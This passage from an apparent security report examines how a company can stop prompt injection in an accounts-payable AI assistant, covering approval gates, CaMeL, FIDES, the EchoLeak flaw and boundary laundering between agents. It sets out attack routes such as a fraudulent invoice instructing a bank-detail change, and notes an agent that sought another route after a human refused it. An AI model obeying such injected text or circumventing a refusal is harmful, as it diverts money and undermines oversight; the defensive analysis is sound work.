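
1. The model requests a tool call, for example to change supplier 1182's account number to one ending 4471.
2. The surrounding software holds the call and sends it to the gate, along with the agent's identity and the task that the clerk assigned.
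3. The gate checks that the request is complete and valid. The supplier must exist, for instance, and the account number must have the right number of digits.
4. The gate looks up the facts it needs in the company's own systems. It ignores the model's explanation, which the invoice may have influenced.
5. The gate applies its rules and returns one of three decisions: allow, block or escalate.
6. If the decision is to allow, the gate issues a credential for this one call and the records system makes the change. A blocked call returns a refusal to the model, and an escalated call waits for a person.
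7. The gate records the request, the facts it used, the version of the rule and the decision.

The rule for bank details might be:

- **Allow** the change if an employee has opened a change request with this supplier and this exact account number, and a second employee has confirmed it by calling the phone number that was on file before the request arrived.
- **Escalate** to the head of accounts payable if the change request exists but nobody has recorded a call.
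- **Block** the change in every other case, including when the gate can't reach the system that stores the change requests.

The fraudulent invoice contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank account to the one ending in 4471. The approval gate blocks the agent's call because no employee has opened a request for that change. The gate does not use the invoice's text, so rewording the instruction would not help the attacker. To get the change through, the attacker would have to deceive two employees, one of whom is talking to the real supplier.

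The last line of the rule makes the gate fail closed, meaning it blocks actions it can't check. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls this the only acceptable default where regulators require guarantees. However, an outage of the gate also stops legitimate changes.

If the assistant can create a second record for the same supplier, or type an account number directly into a payment, it can divert the money without changing any bank details. The company therefore needs rules for every action with the same effect. It must also prevent the assistant from bypassing the gate. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent's own code calls the gate and could skip it, from enforced compliance, in which every action must pass through the gate before it runs. An agent that can write and run code might call the records system directly,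 so that system should accept changes only with a credential from the gate.

Some companies use a second AI model to review proposed actions. This can help with ambiguous cases that no fixed rule covers. But OpenAI calls such checks advisory and says they should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

### Rules that depend on what the agent has already read

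The bank-details rule is applied to each request separately, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier about a delivery date. This is normally harmless, but if the assistant has just read every other supplier's bank details, the email could be leaking them. Kaptein and colleagues use a similar example, in which an agent reads a database and then sends an external email, and neither step looks like a violation by itself.

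They define a policy as a function that takes the agent's history into account:

`π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

The four inputs are:

- `A`, the agent, with registered details such as its purpose and owner;
- `P`, the path so far, meaning every completed step with its type, input and output;
- `s*`, the proposed action and its input, but not its output, since it hasn't run yet;
- `Σ`, information shared across the company's agents, such as which of them have opened which categories of data.

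The result is the probability that carrying out `s*` would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic, so an auditor can reproduce any decision. An ordinary permission is a simple case of this function that ignores the path and returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. It therefore returns the same value for the email before and after the assistant reads the bank details.

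Their policy against data leaks does use the path. The company gives each data source a sensitivity level. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the policy divides the highest level the agent has read by the top of the scale. Actions that send nothing outside score 0. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, a public price list has level 1 and the supplier bank file has level 9. The email about the delivery date scores 0.1 if the assistant has read only the price list, and 0.9 if it has read the bank file. The gate only has to store the highest level so far, so it doesn't have to search the whole history each time.

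With several policies, the gate combines their scores into one:

`v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)`

Three policies that each return 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Kaptein and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. That holds only if the violations are independent, and violations of two policies that both react to the bank file are not. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can add up and block useful work, and they suggest running a new policy in a mode that only records its scores before letting it block anything.

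Depending on the score, the gate lets the action pass, blocks it, or "steers" the agent by pausing it to add a warning or ask a person. Setting the thresholds is a business decision. A gate that blocks every action prevents all violations but also stops the agent from completing any task, so the proposed goal is to maximise useful work while keeping expected violations within a fixed limit.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. All three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a gate, and they say the gate's scores are currently ratings of severity, not tested probabilities. A score of 0.9 means "serious" rather than a 90% probability. For most companies, the useful part is probably the simplest, a yes-or-no rule such as "no external email after reading the bank file". The authors expect most policies to take this form.

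Even a simple rule of this kind can be too broad. The assistant consults supplier records all morning, so by half past nine every outgoing email may score 0.9, even if it contains nothing confidential. The company could avoid this by handling correspondence in a separate session that never opens the bank file. Designs that separate instructions from data can track individual values more precisely.

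### What makes an approval meaningful

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. If the agent decided when to ask, an attacker could write in an invoice that the head of accounts payable had already agreed, and the agent might not ask for approval.

Whether an action requires approval should depend on what it does, which isn't always obvious from the tool. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can continue its work. Even if the company's rules permit the vendor and the amount, the renewal needs a person's approval because it commits the company to a contract.

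The approver needs enough information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products request approval without giving any context, while others show the raw command, which people without technical training typically can't judge. Programmers also struggle to judge raw commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests also showing whether the user could recover from the action.

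For a change of bank details, the clerk should see the old and new account numbers, the document that prompted the request, whether anyone has phoned the supplier, and the date and amount of the next payment. The gate should take these facts from company records, because the hostile invoice can influence a summary written by the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that give reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

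An approval must also apply to the exact parameters that the clerk saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering", in which the executed action differs from the approved one. A sample policy from Kaptein and colleagues could allow this, because it blocks an external action unless the path contains a human approval. Taken literally, the policy would permit an email to a stranger if the clerk had earlier approved an email to a supplier.

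To prevent this, the gate can store the approved supplier, old account number and new account number with an expiry time, and run the change only once. Immediately before the change, it compares the stored values with the request and with the current record. If one digit differs, the approval is void and the clerk has to decide again.

An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another way to do the same thing. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. If a clerk refuses to change an account number, for example, the assistant might next propose a new supplier record with that number in it. The gate can prevent this by blocking any later request that uses the refused account number.

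### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% in August. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they are willing to reject some proposals.

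Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

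Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them less careful than a clerk responsible for the company's money. Even so, the result should worry any company that relies on a long series of quick approvals. It applies less to a clerk who reviews two bank changes a week and phones the supplier each time.

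Other users skip approval prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. Some reports involved both.

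Asking users to write permission rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared this method with two others, including ordinary case-by-case approval. Users who wrote their own rules had weaker protection, although only the difference from case-by-case approval was statistically reliable. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group. Part of the reason is that 114 of their 140 rules required the agent to ask the user, and only 26 settled a decision in advance.

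Attackers could exploit fatigue, for example with an invoice that makes the assistant request approval for twenty trivial corrections before it proposes the bank change. The gate can limit this by capping the number of requests per session and sending bank changes to a different person. Fewer approval requests don't have to mean less supervision. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

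### What tight limits cost

One objection to these limits is that they remove the reason for having an agent. If a clerk has to approve every lookup, the accounts assistant saves no time. OpenAI also warns that strict controls may drive users towards tools with less oversight.

There are few published measurements of how much requiring approval slows work, and most come from coding. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. This gives a rough idea of the effect of constant approval, but customers who adopted auto mode may already have differed from the others, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

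In Anthropic's tests of the auto mode classifier, a fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, reduced this to 0.4%. But it also increased the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, although that sample contained only 52 actions. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

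Some limits barely interfere with an agent's work. In the study of user-written rules, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked all overreach involving that data without blocking any action the tasks required. Removing the accounts assistant's ability to export the supplier list would probably interfere just as little, because processing an invoice never requires it.

A newer argument for loosening limits is that models have become much better at resisting injected instructions. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to attack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. Even without auto mode's protection, the average success rate was 0.09%. Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that he thinks auto mode might miss, in which an apparently ordinary setup instruction installs a malicious package. He still prefers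 to keep dangerous data and tools out of an agent's reach. His caution seems right for bank details, because a fraudster can keep trying new wordings with almost no effort, and the limit only requires the finance department to make an occasional phone call.

The best reply to the objection is that limits can vary with how easily the company can reverse an action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Anthropic's auto mode does something similar. It lets the agent read files freely and edit files inside the project, where users can review the changes through version control, and it sends riskier actions to the classifier. For the accounts assistant, the limits might be:

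| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier or purchase order | Nothing has changed | Allow |
| Draft a reply to a supplier | Yes, by deleting the draft | Allow |
| Schedule a payment to an account already on file | Yes, until the money leaves | Allow up to a spending limit |
| Change bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Require a change request and a phone call |
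| Email the supplier list outside the company | No | Block |

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on what happens afterward. Looking up a record changes nothing, but if the assistant later sends the contents to a stranger, the company can't undo the disclosure. The company can easily restore a changed account number before a payment goes out, but restoring it afterward may be worthless. A two-day hold on the first payment to a changed account would give the company more time to restore the number, but it would make some payments late and annoy a few suppliers.

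## Preventing untrusted text from steering the agent

Access limits and approvals restrict what the accounts assistant can do after it has followed hostile instructions. A company can also try to stop the invoice from influencing the assistant's actions. It can use a model that resists injected instructions, which lowers the odds of a successful attack. It can also arrange the surrounding software so that the model that chooses the actions never reads the invoice. This separation can rule out some attacks, but the assistant then completes fewer of its ordinary tasks.

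### Why a model can't guarantee the boundary

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. To support this, he compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written program pastes them into its own query. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text, so the database engine never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains.

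He starts from the premise that instructions and data reach the model in a single stream of text. Software usually puts markers around the clerk's request and each tool result, but the markers are part of the same stream. The premise applies to a single model, but an agent can contain more than one, and a designer can restore some of the separation between instructions and data by giving two models different text.

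The model doesn't enforce a boundary between trusted and untrusted text in its input stream, because it only predicts the next piece of text. A well-trained model may ignore the instruction in the invoice almost every time, but a parameterised query prevents a database engine from ever running the text as a command.

David C infers that training, marking and detection can only make injection less likely. This is logically the weakest step in his argument, since a model with no built-in distinction between instructions and data could in principle learn a perfect one. He concludes only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. Even if someone did, nobody could confirm it. An engineer can read the code around a parameterised query and see that the user's text will never run. The engineer can only test a model on many invoices and count the failures, and an attacker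 will write an invoice that wasn't in the test.

David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, unlike classical confused deputy vulnerabilities, which engineers can fix. He concludes that designers should limit what a successful injection can do. The acceptable failure rate depends on the stakes. If an assistant that sorts newsletters follows injected instructions in one of every thousand emails, a user might miss a newsletter. The same rate is unacceptable for an assistant that can redirect a $50,000 payment. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

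### Training, marking and filtering

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The company's standing instructions come first and the clerk's request second, while the text of an invoice has no authority. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods as fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies, and preference optimisation, in which it learns from comparisons between better and worse replies.

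*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested a small Llama model on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office work in four simulated settings (workspace, travel, banking and Slack) and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Fine-tuning cut the success rate from 4.24% to 0.91%, and adding preference optimisation cut it to zero. The original model completed only a quarter of the users' tasks under attack, so some attacks may have failed because it was too weak to carry them out.

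Marking labels the untrusted text and leaves the model unchanged. The software might enclose the invoice in tags and tell the model that everything inside them is data. Spotlighting marks or encodes the text throughout so that its origin stands out. Sandwich prompting repeats the clerk's request after the invoice, so the last instruction the model reads is legitimate. All of these methods make injection harder, but they change only the text the model reads, and the model still has to act on that text correctly.

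The crudest input filters block a list of known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on such lists because an attacker can rephrase the instruction in endless ways. DataFilter, a defence that Peters-Gill and colleagues describe, instead uses a separately trained model. The model reads the user's request and the untrusted data, then tries to remove instructions from the data while keeping what the task needs.

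Invoices are hard to filter because genuine ones contain instructions, such as "Please pay the account below by 30 June". Deleting every request would remove the payment request the agent needs to process. A filter that keeps plausible requests will also keep a well-written fraudulent one, though it works better against requests that don't belong in an invoice, such as an order to export the supplier list.

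### How well models resist injection

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on an extended version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. They ran each model on 949 tasks containing injected instructions. In the baseline test, the models had no defences apart from their own training.

| Model | Successful attacks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
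| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0–0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.9–2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 1.4–3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 21.9–27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 33.1–39.3% |

The two strongest models did far better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so training has evidently helped. All five models have newer successors, and the Gemini results in particular are weak evidence about Google's current models. Flash Lite's low figure isn't evidence of good security, because the model completed only 28% of the harmless tasks when nobody was attacking and may also have been bad at following the attacker's instructions. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and it might be less cautious in a real finance department.

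Zero successes in 949 tasks is also compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, someone who sent 500 different fraudulent invoices would have about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰), if the attempts were independent. Real attackers learn from their failures, and published defences have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large red-teaming exercise in which adaptive attacks had some success against every frontier model tested.

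### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an outsider bypass several preventive layers by sending an employee one email. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. When the employee later asked it an ordinary question, it could leak internal data in the process, even if the employee hadn't clicked on anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and disclosed it in June 2025.

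Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed an email worded as if for a human reader. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing a link. The browser loaded content only from approved addresses, but an approved Microsoft service could forward a request to an outside address. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customers had been affected.

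Each of these layers probably stopped many cruder attacks. But once the classifier missed the email, an outsider's text and the company's private data were in the same context, and preventing a leak depended on catching the data on its way out.

### How CaMeL processes an invoice

David C recommends putting more effort into safeguards that don't depend on a language model. One simple rule, which he credits to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A company wouldn't let an unknown supplier change its bank records, so a model reading that supplier's invoice shouldn't be able to change them either.

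This rule, applied strictly, would prevent the accounts assistant from paying anyone. Willison's Dual LLM pattern, from 2023, avoids this problem by splitting the work between a privileged model, which chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this pattern. Its privileged model writes the entire plan as a short program before any untrusted text arrives.

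Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay whichever open purchase order the next invoice bills. The program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_next_invoice()
for order in open_purchase_orders():
    matches = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Does this invoice bill this order?",
        invoice, order, answer=yes_or_no)
    if matches:
        schedule_payment(order.account_on_file, order.amount)
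```

CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program. It hasn't seen the invoice and never will.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores it with labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model compares the invoice with each purchase order and answers yes or no. It also reads the hostile instruction to replace the bank details, and the instruction may well fool it.
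4. The interpreter labels each answer as derived from the invoice. The account number and the amount come from the company's own records, so it labels them as trusted.
5. Before scheduling the payment, the interpreter runs a policy function, which inspects the labels and allows or denies the call.

The hostile instruction fails because the program contains no step that changes bank details, and the quarantined model can't add one by answering yes or no. Hostile text still enters a model's context (E1), but no model requests the change (E2). This defence works even if the attacker's wording is new, because the interpreter doesn't need to recognise it.

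The labels matter when the plan itself uses something from the invoice. If the privileged model had written a program that paid the account number printed on the invoice, the attacker would need no extra step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a rule that would catch this:

`AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))`

`AG` means "at every point in every possible run". The rule forbids the program from sending money if the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted content. CaMeL's own policies are Python functions that make similar checks when the program calls a tool. The example program satisfies the rule because it takes the amount from the purchase order. If it took the amount from the invoice, the interpreter would block the payment even if the two amounts matched.

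### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow a plan set in advance by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one. The policy functions also limit which data may go into each tool call.

The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that an attacker could use social engineering to get hostile text into that request. For example, a clerk who pastes a paragraph from a supplier's email into the chat window gives it directly to the privileged model.

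CaMeL's implementation also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL labels a variable when a branch that depends on a secret changes it, but not when that branch doesn't run. An unchanged variable can therefore reveal, for example, whether an account balance exceeds some amount. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Each retry can leak one bit, so enough retries could leak a whole secret. The CaMeL paper doesn't include a mathematical proof that the tracking is sound, and lists this as important future work.

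When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policy checks off, one task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model couldn't know what the file would contain, so it wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The plan was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but it was so general that whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. A clerk's request to "do whatever the supplier's email asks" could lead the assistant to write the same kind of plan.

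### What separation costs

CaMeL blocks nearly every attack in AgentDojo, but estimates of how many ordinary tasks it can still complete vary widely. Tallam and Miller give its original score as 67% of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a much lower figure using an adapted version of the published code. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Garby and colleagues ran each banking task three times with GPT-5.2.

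| Test of CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation, according to Tallam and Miller | 67% | 2, according to Garby and colleagues |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all tasks | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policy checks off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policy checks on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |

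These tests used different models and settings, so the numbers aren't a ranking. The two banking rows are the most informative because only the policy checks differ. Turning the checks on stopped the one remaining attack but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. Several banking tasks, like accounts payable work, require the agent to read a bill or letter and act on its contents, which the checks forbid.

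Other tasks fail because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. It can't adjust its plan after reading a tool's output, so it needs a description of the output's format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better planners should continue to reduce these failures, though they won't help with tasks that the policy forbids.

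CaMeL is also much slower than filters or marking, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because each task may involve writing a program, correcting its errors and calling the quarantined model repeatedly. Tallam and Miller suggest replacing some of those calls with ordinary parsing software. For example, if suppliers send invoices in a standard electronic format, a parser can extract the amount without using a language model that text in the invoice could manipulate.

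### Later versions of CaMeL

CaMeL checks its policies as the program runs, so it may discover a violation only after most of the work is done. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every possible sequence of steps and uses a standard verification tool to look for a sequence that violates a policy. If it finds one, it sends that sequence back to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program.

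This also allows rules about the order of steps. The finance department could prohibit plans that change a supplier's bank details before getting confirmation by phone. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison favors CaMeLoT, as its authors acknowledge, because they chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. Some facts, such as who can currently read a shared file, are unknown until the program runs. CaMeLoT can fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies and leaves the rest to CaMeL.

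A more serious problem appears when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a coworker a summary of the applicants. The database agent and the coordinator both handled the instruction safely as data. But the coordinator inserted the summary into its message to the third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model read the whole message, including the planted instruction, as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

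They call this boundary laundering and prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source, even if every agent is secure on its own. For example, if a purchasing agent writes "Acme has moved to the account ending 4471" in a message to the accounts assistant, running CaMeL on both agents doesn't help.

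Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into two parts. One part holds instructions and can't include anything that came from a tool. The other holds data, with its labels, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. In an extended AgentDojo test, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra separation lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

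### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which uses similar labels but keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can adjust its plan as results arrive. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about the text.

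Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label records whether it is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be a list of the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label in both respects:

- **Integrity:** trusted data combined with untrusted data is untrusted.
- **Confidentiality:** only people who could read every source may read the result.

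Suppose only the clerk and the head of accounts can read the supplier bank file, and only the clerk and a supplier can read an email. A reply that draws on both has the readers {clerk, head} ∩ {clerk, supplier} = {clerk}, so the assistant can't send it to the supplier on its own. Tracking readers this way is more precise than the rule by Kaptein and colleagues, which treats every outgoing email as risky once the agent has opened the bank file. If the bank file stays in a variable, the assistant can still send an email about a delivery date.

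FIDES can also account for how much information a value could carry. A free-text answer from the quarantined model could contain a new injected instruction, but a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit. A company could therefore let the assistant act on the answer to "Does this invoice match the order?" but not on a summary of the invoice.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, by now an old model. An ordinary agent without policy checks let 152 attacks through. FIDES without the checks let 21 through, because the model could still choose to open the variables. With the checks on, no attack truly succeeded against either agent, so the difference was in how much work they could still do:

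| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES recovered much of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where the checks blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. But even an ideal model couldn't complete every banking task, because some require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

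Costa and colleagues deliberately limited the guarantee to where data goes, so FIDES doesn't control what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant contacts a supplier only when the company's balance is low, the supplier can learn something about the balance from an email that doesn't mention it. To block such inferences, FIDES would have to block most actions after the agent had read anything confidential.

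Companies can now try the design in Microsoft's Agent Framework, which added FIDES as an experimental feature in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its output as trusted and public by default. A lookup tool that returns the free-text notes in a supplier record could easily go unlabelled, and an attacker's words in those notes would then count as trusted. Treating unlabelled tools as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept that. When a call breaks a policy, the software can ask a person to approve it instead of blocking it, which brings back the problem of tired approvers.

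Labels can be wrong even when a developer has thought about them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a GitHub prototype that labels files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private repositories as trusted. This is a reasonable first approximation, but employees often copy outside text into private repositories. The article also proposes treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels, which an agent couldn't use after reading both untrusted and private data. That would block many leaks like EchoLeak, but EchoLeak itself went through an approved host, so someone would still have to check what the approved services do with a request.

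### What separation can't stop

An attacker who can't add steps to a plan may still influence which of its existing steps run. Researchers call this branch steering. In the example program, a fraudulent invoice could cause the quarantined model to return "yes" for an order that the supplier hasn't delivered. The company would then pay too early, but it would pay the real supplier the agreed amount. An attacker could do more harm if the plan contained a more dangerous branch.

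The problem grows with the size of the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A plan written in advance has to allow for every window that might appear, so these plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) confirmed that trusted planning alone doesn't stop untrusted values from steering an agent down a branch the plan permits. It proposes constraints on each branch, including permissions that expire when the agent moves to the next one. A company can avoid much of the problem by connecting the assistant directly to the payment system instead of letting it click through the screens.

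Separation also doesn't protect people who read the agent's output. Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the agent would pass it on without breaking any policy. An invoice could also make the model write "This supplier has changed banks; please update the record." A clerk who reads that might update the record, even though the agent took no forbidden action.

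The hardest case for the finance department is an invoice with no hidden instruction. It has the supplier's logo, a real order number and a valid account number that belongs to the attacker. The clerk asks the assistant to update the supplier's record from the invoice. The privileged model writes a sensible plan and the quarantined model copies the number correctly. The label marks the number as coming from an outside document, but so does the label on every honest change of bank details. If the policy allows such changes, the fraud succeeds. Blocking them would also prevent suppliers from changing banks through the assistant.

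Garby and colleagues ran into this limit with their own agent, Randori, which has the mathematical proof that CaMeL lacks. Only two attacks succeeded across 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user told the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels that track where data came from can't show whose bank account a number belongs to. The CaMeL paper reports a failure of the same kind and places it outside the threats CaMeL was meant to address.

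Randori allowed the payment because it can "endorse" a value, meaning that the plan marks untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks that depend on a file. Endorsement is useful because the plan shows auditors where the decision to trust data was made. But if a model endorses a number before anyone has seen it, the endorsement is based only on an assumption that the source will be honest. For bank details, the finance department should reserve endorsement for an employee who has confirmed the change with the supplier by phone.

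## Detecting injected instructions and the actions they cause

Some attacks will get past every preventive control the finance department can afford, so it also needs detective controls. Their value depends on how many of their alarms are real and whether someone can respond before the money is gone.

### What a company can observe

Each of the four events in the accounts example leaves different evidence:

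| Event | What the company can observe | What this can reveal | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: text enters | The invoice's text and source | An attempted attack, even one the model ignores | Whether the model will comply |
| E2: model requests | The proposed tool call and the clerk's task | An action nobody asked for | Whether an action that fits the task is fraudulent |
| E3: call executes | The old and new values in the supplier record | What changed | Why it changed |
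| E4: money leaves | The bank statement and, later, a complaint from the unpaid supplier | The loss | Whether other suppliers' payments will follow |

The evidence gets stronger from E1 to E4, but it also arrives later, which makes it less useful. A suspicious sentence in an invoice may have no effect on the agent. A supplier asking why it hasn't been paid is close to proof that the money went to the wrong account, but the question may arrive a month after the payment.

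The evidence also comes from different systems. The assistant's software handles the invoice and the proposed call, while the records system and the bank hold the results. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside what an agent's monitoring covers. To find out what happened at E3, the company should therefore check the records system rather than rely on the assistant's account.

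### What a useful log entry contains

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a log format that follows each action from the model's request to its effects. It has eight fields. If the finance department had no policy gate, the entry for the fraudulent change might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | Change supplier 1182's account to the one ending 4471 |
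| Policy evaluation | Format check passed; no rule on bank changes |
| Human approval | None |
| Execution | The exact update sent to the records system |
| Effects | Account ending 2093 replaced by account ending 4471 |
| Context provenance | Invoice from an outside email at 09:12, with a hash of the file; supplier record; live system |
| Code provenance | Versions of the assistant and its tools |
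| Delegation provenance | No other agent involved |

Provenance is a record of which source a piece of data, a memory or an action came from. For prompt injection, the most important field is context provenance, which lists everything the model had read by the time it acted. Without that list, an investigator can see that the assistant changed an account number at 09:14 but has to guess why.

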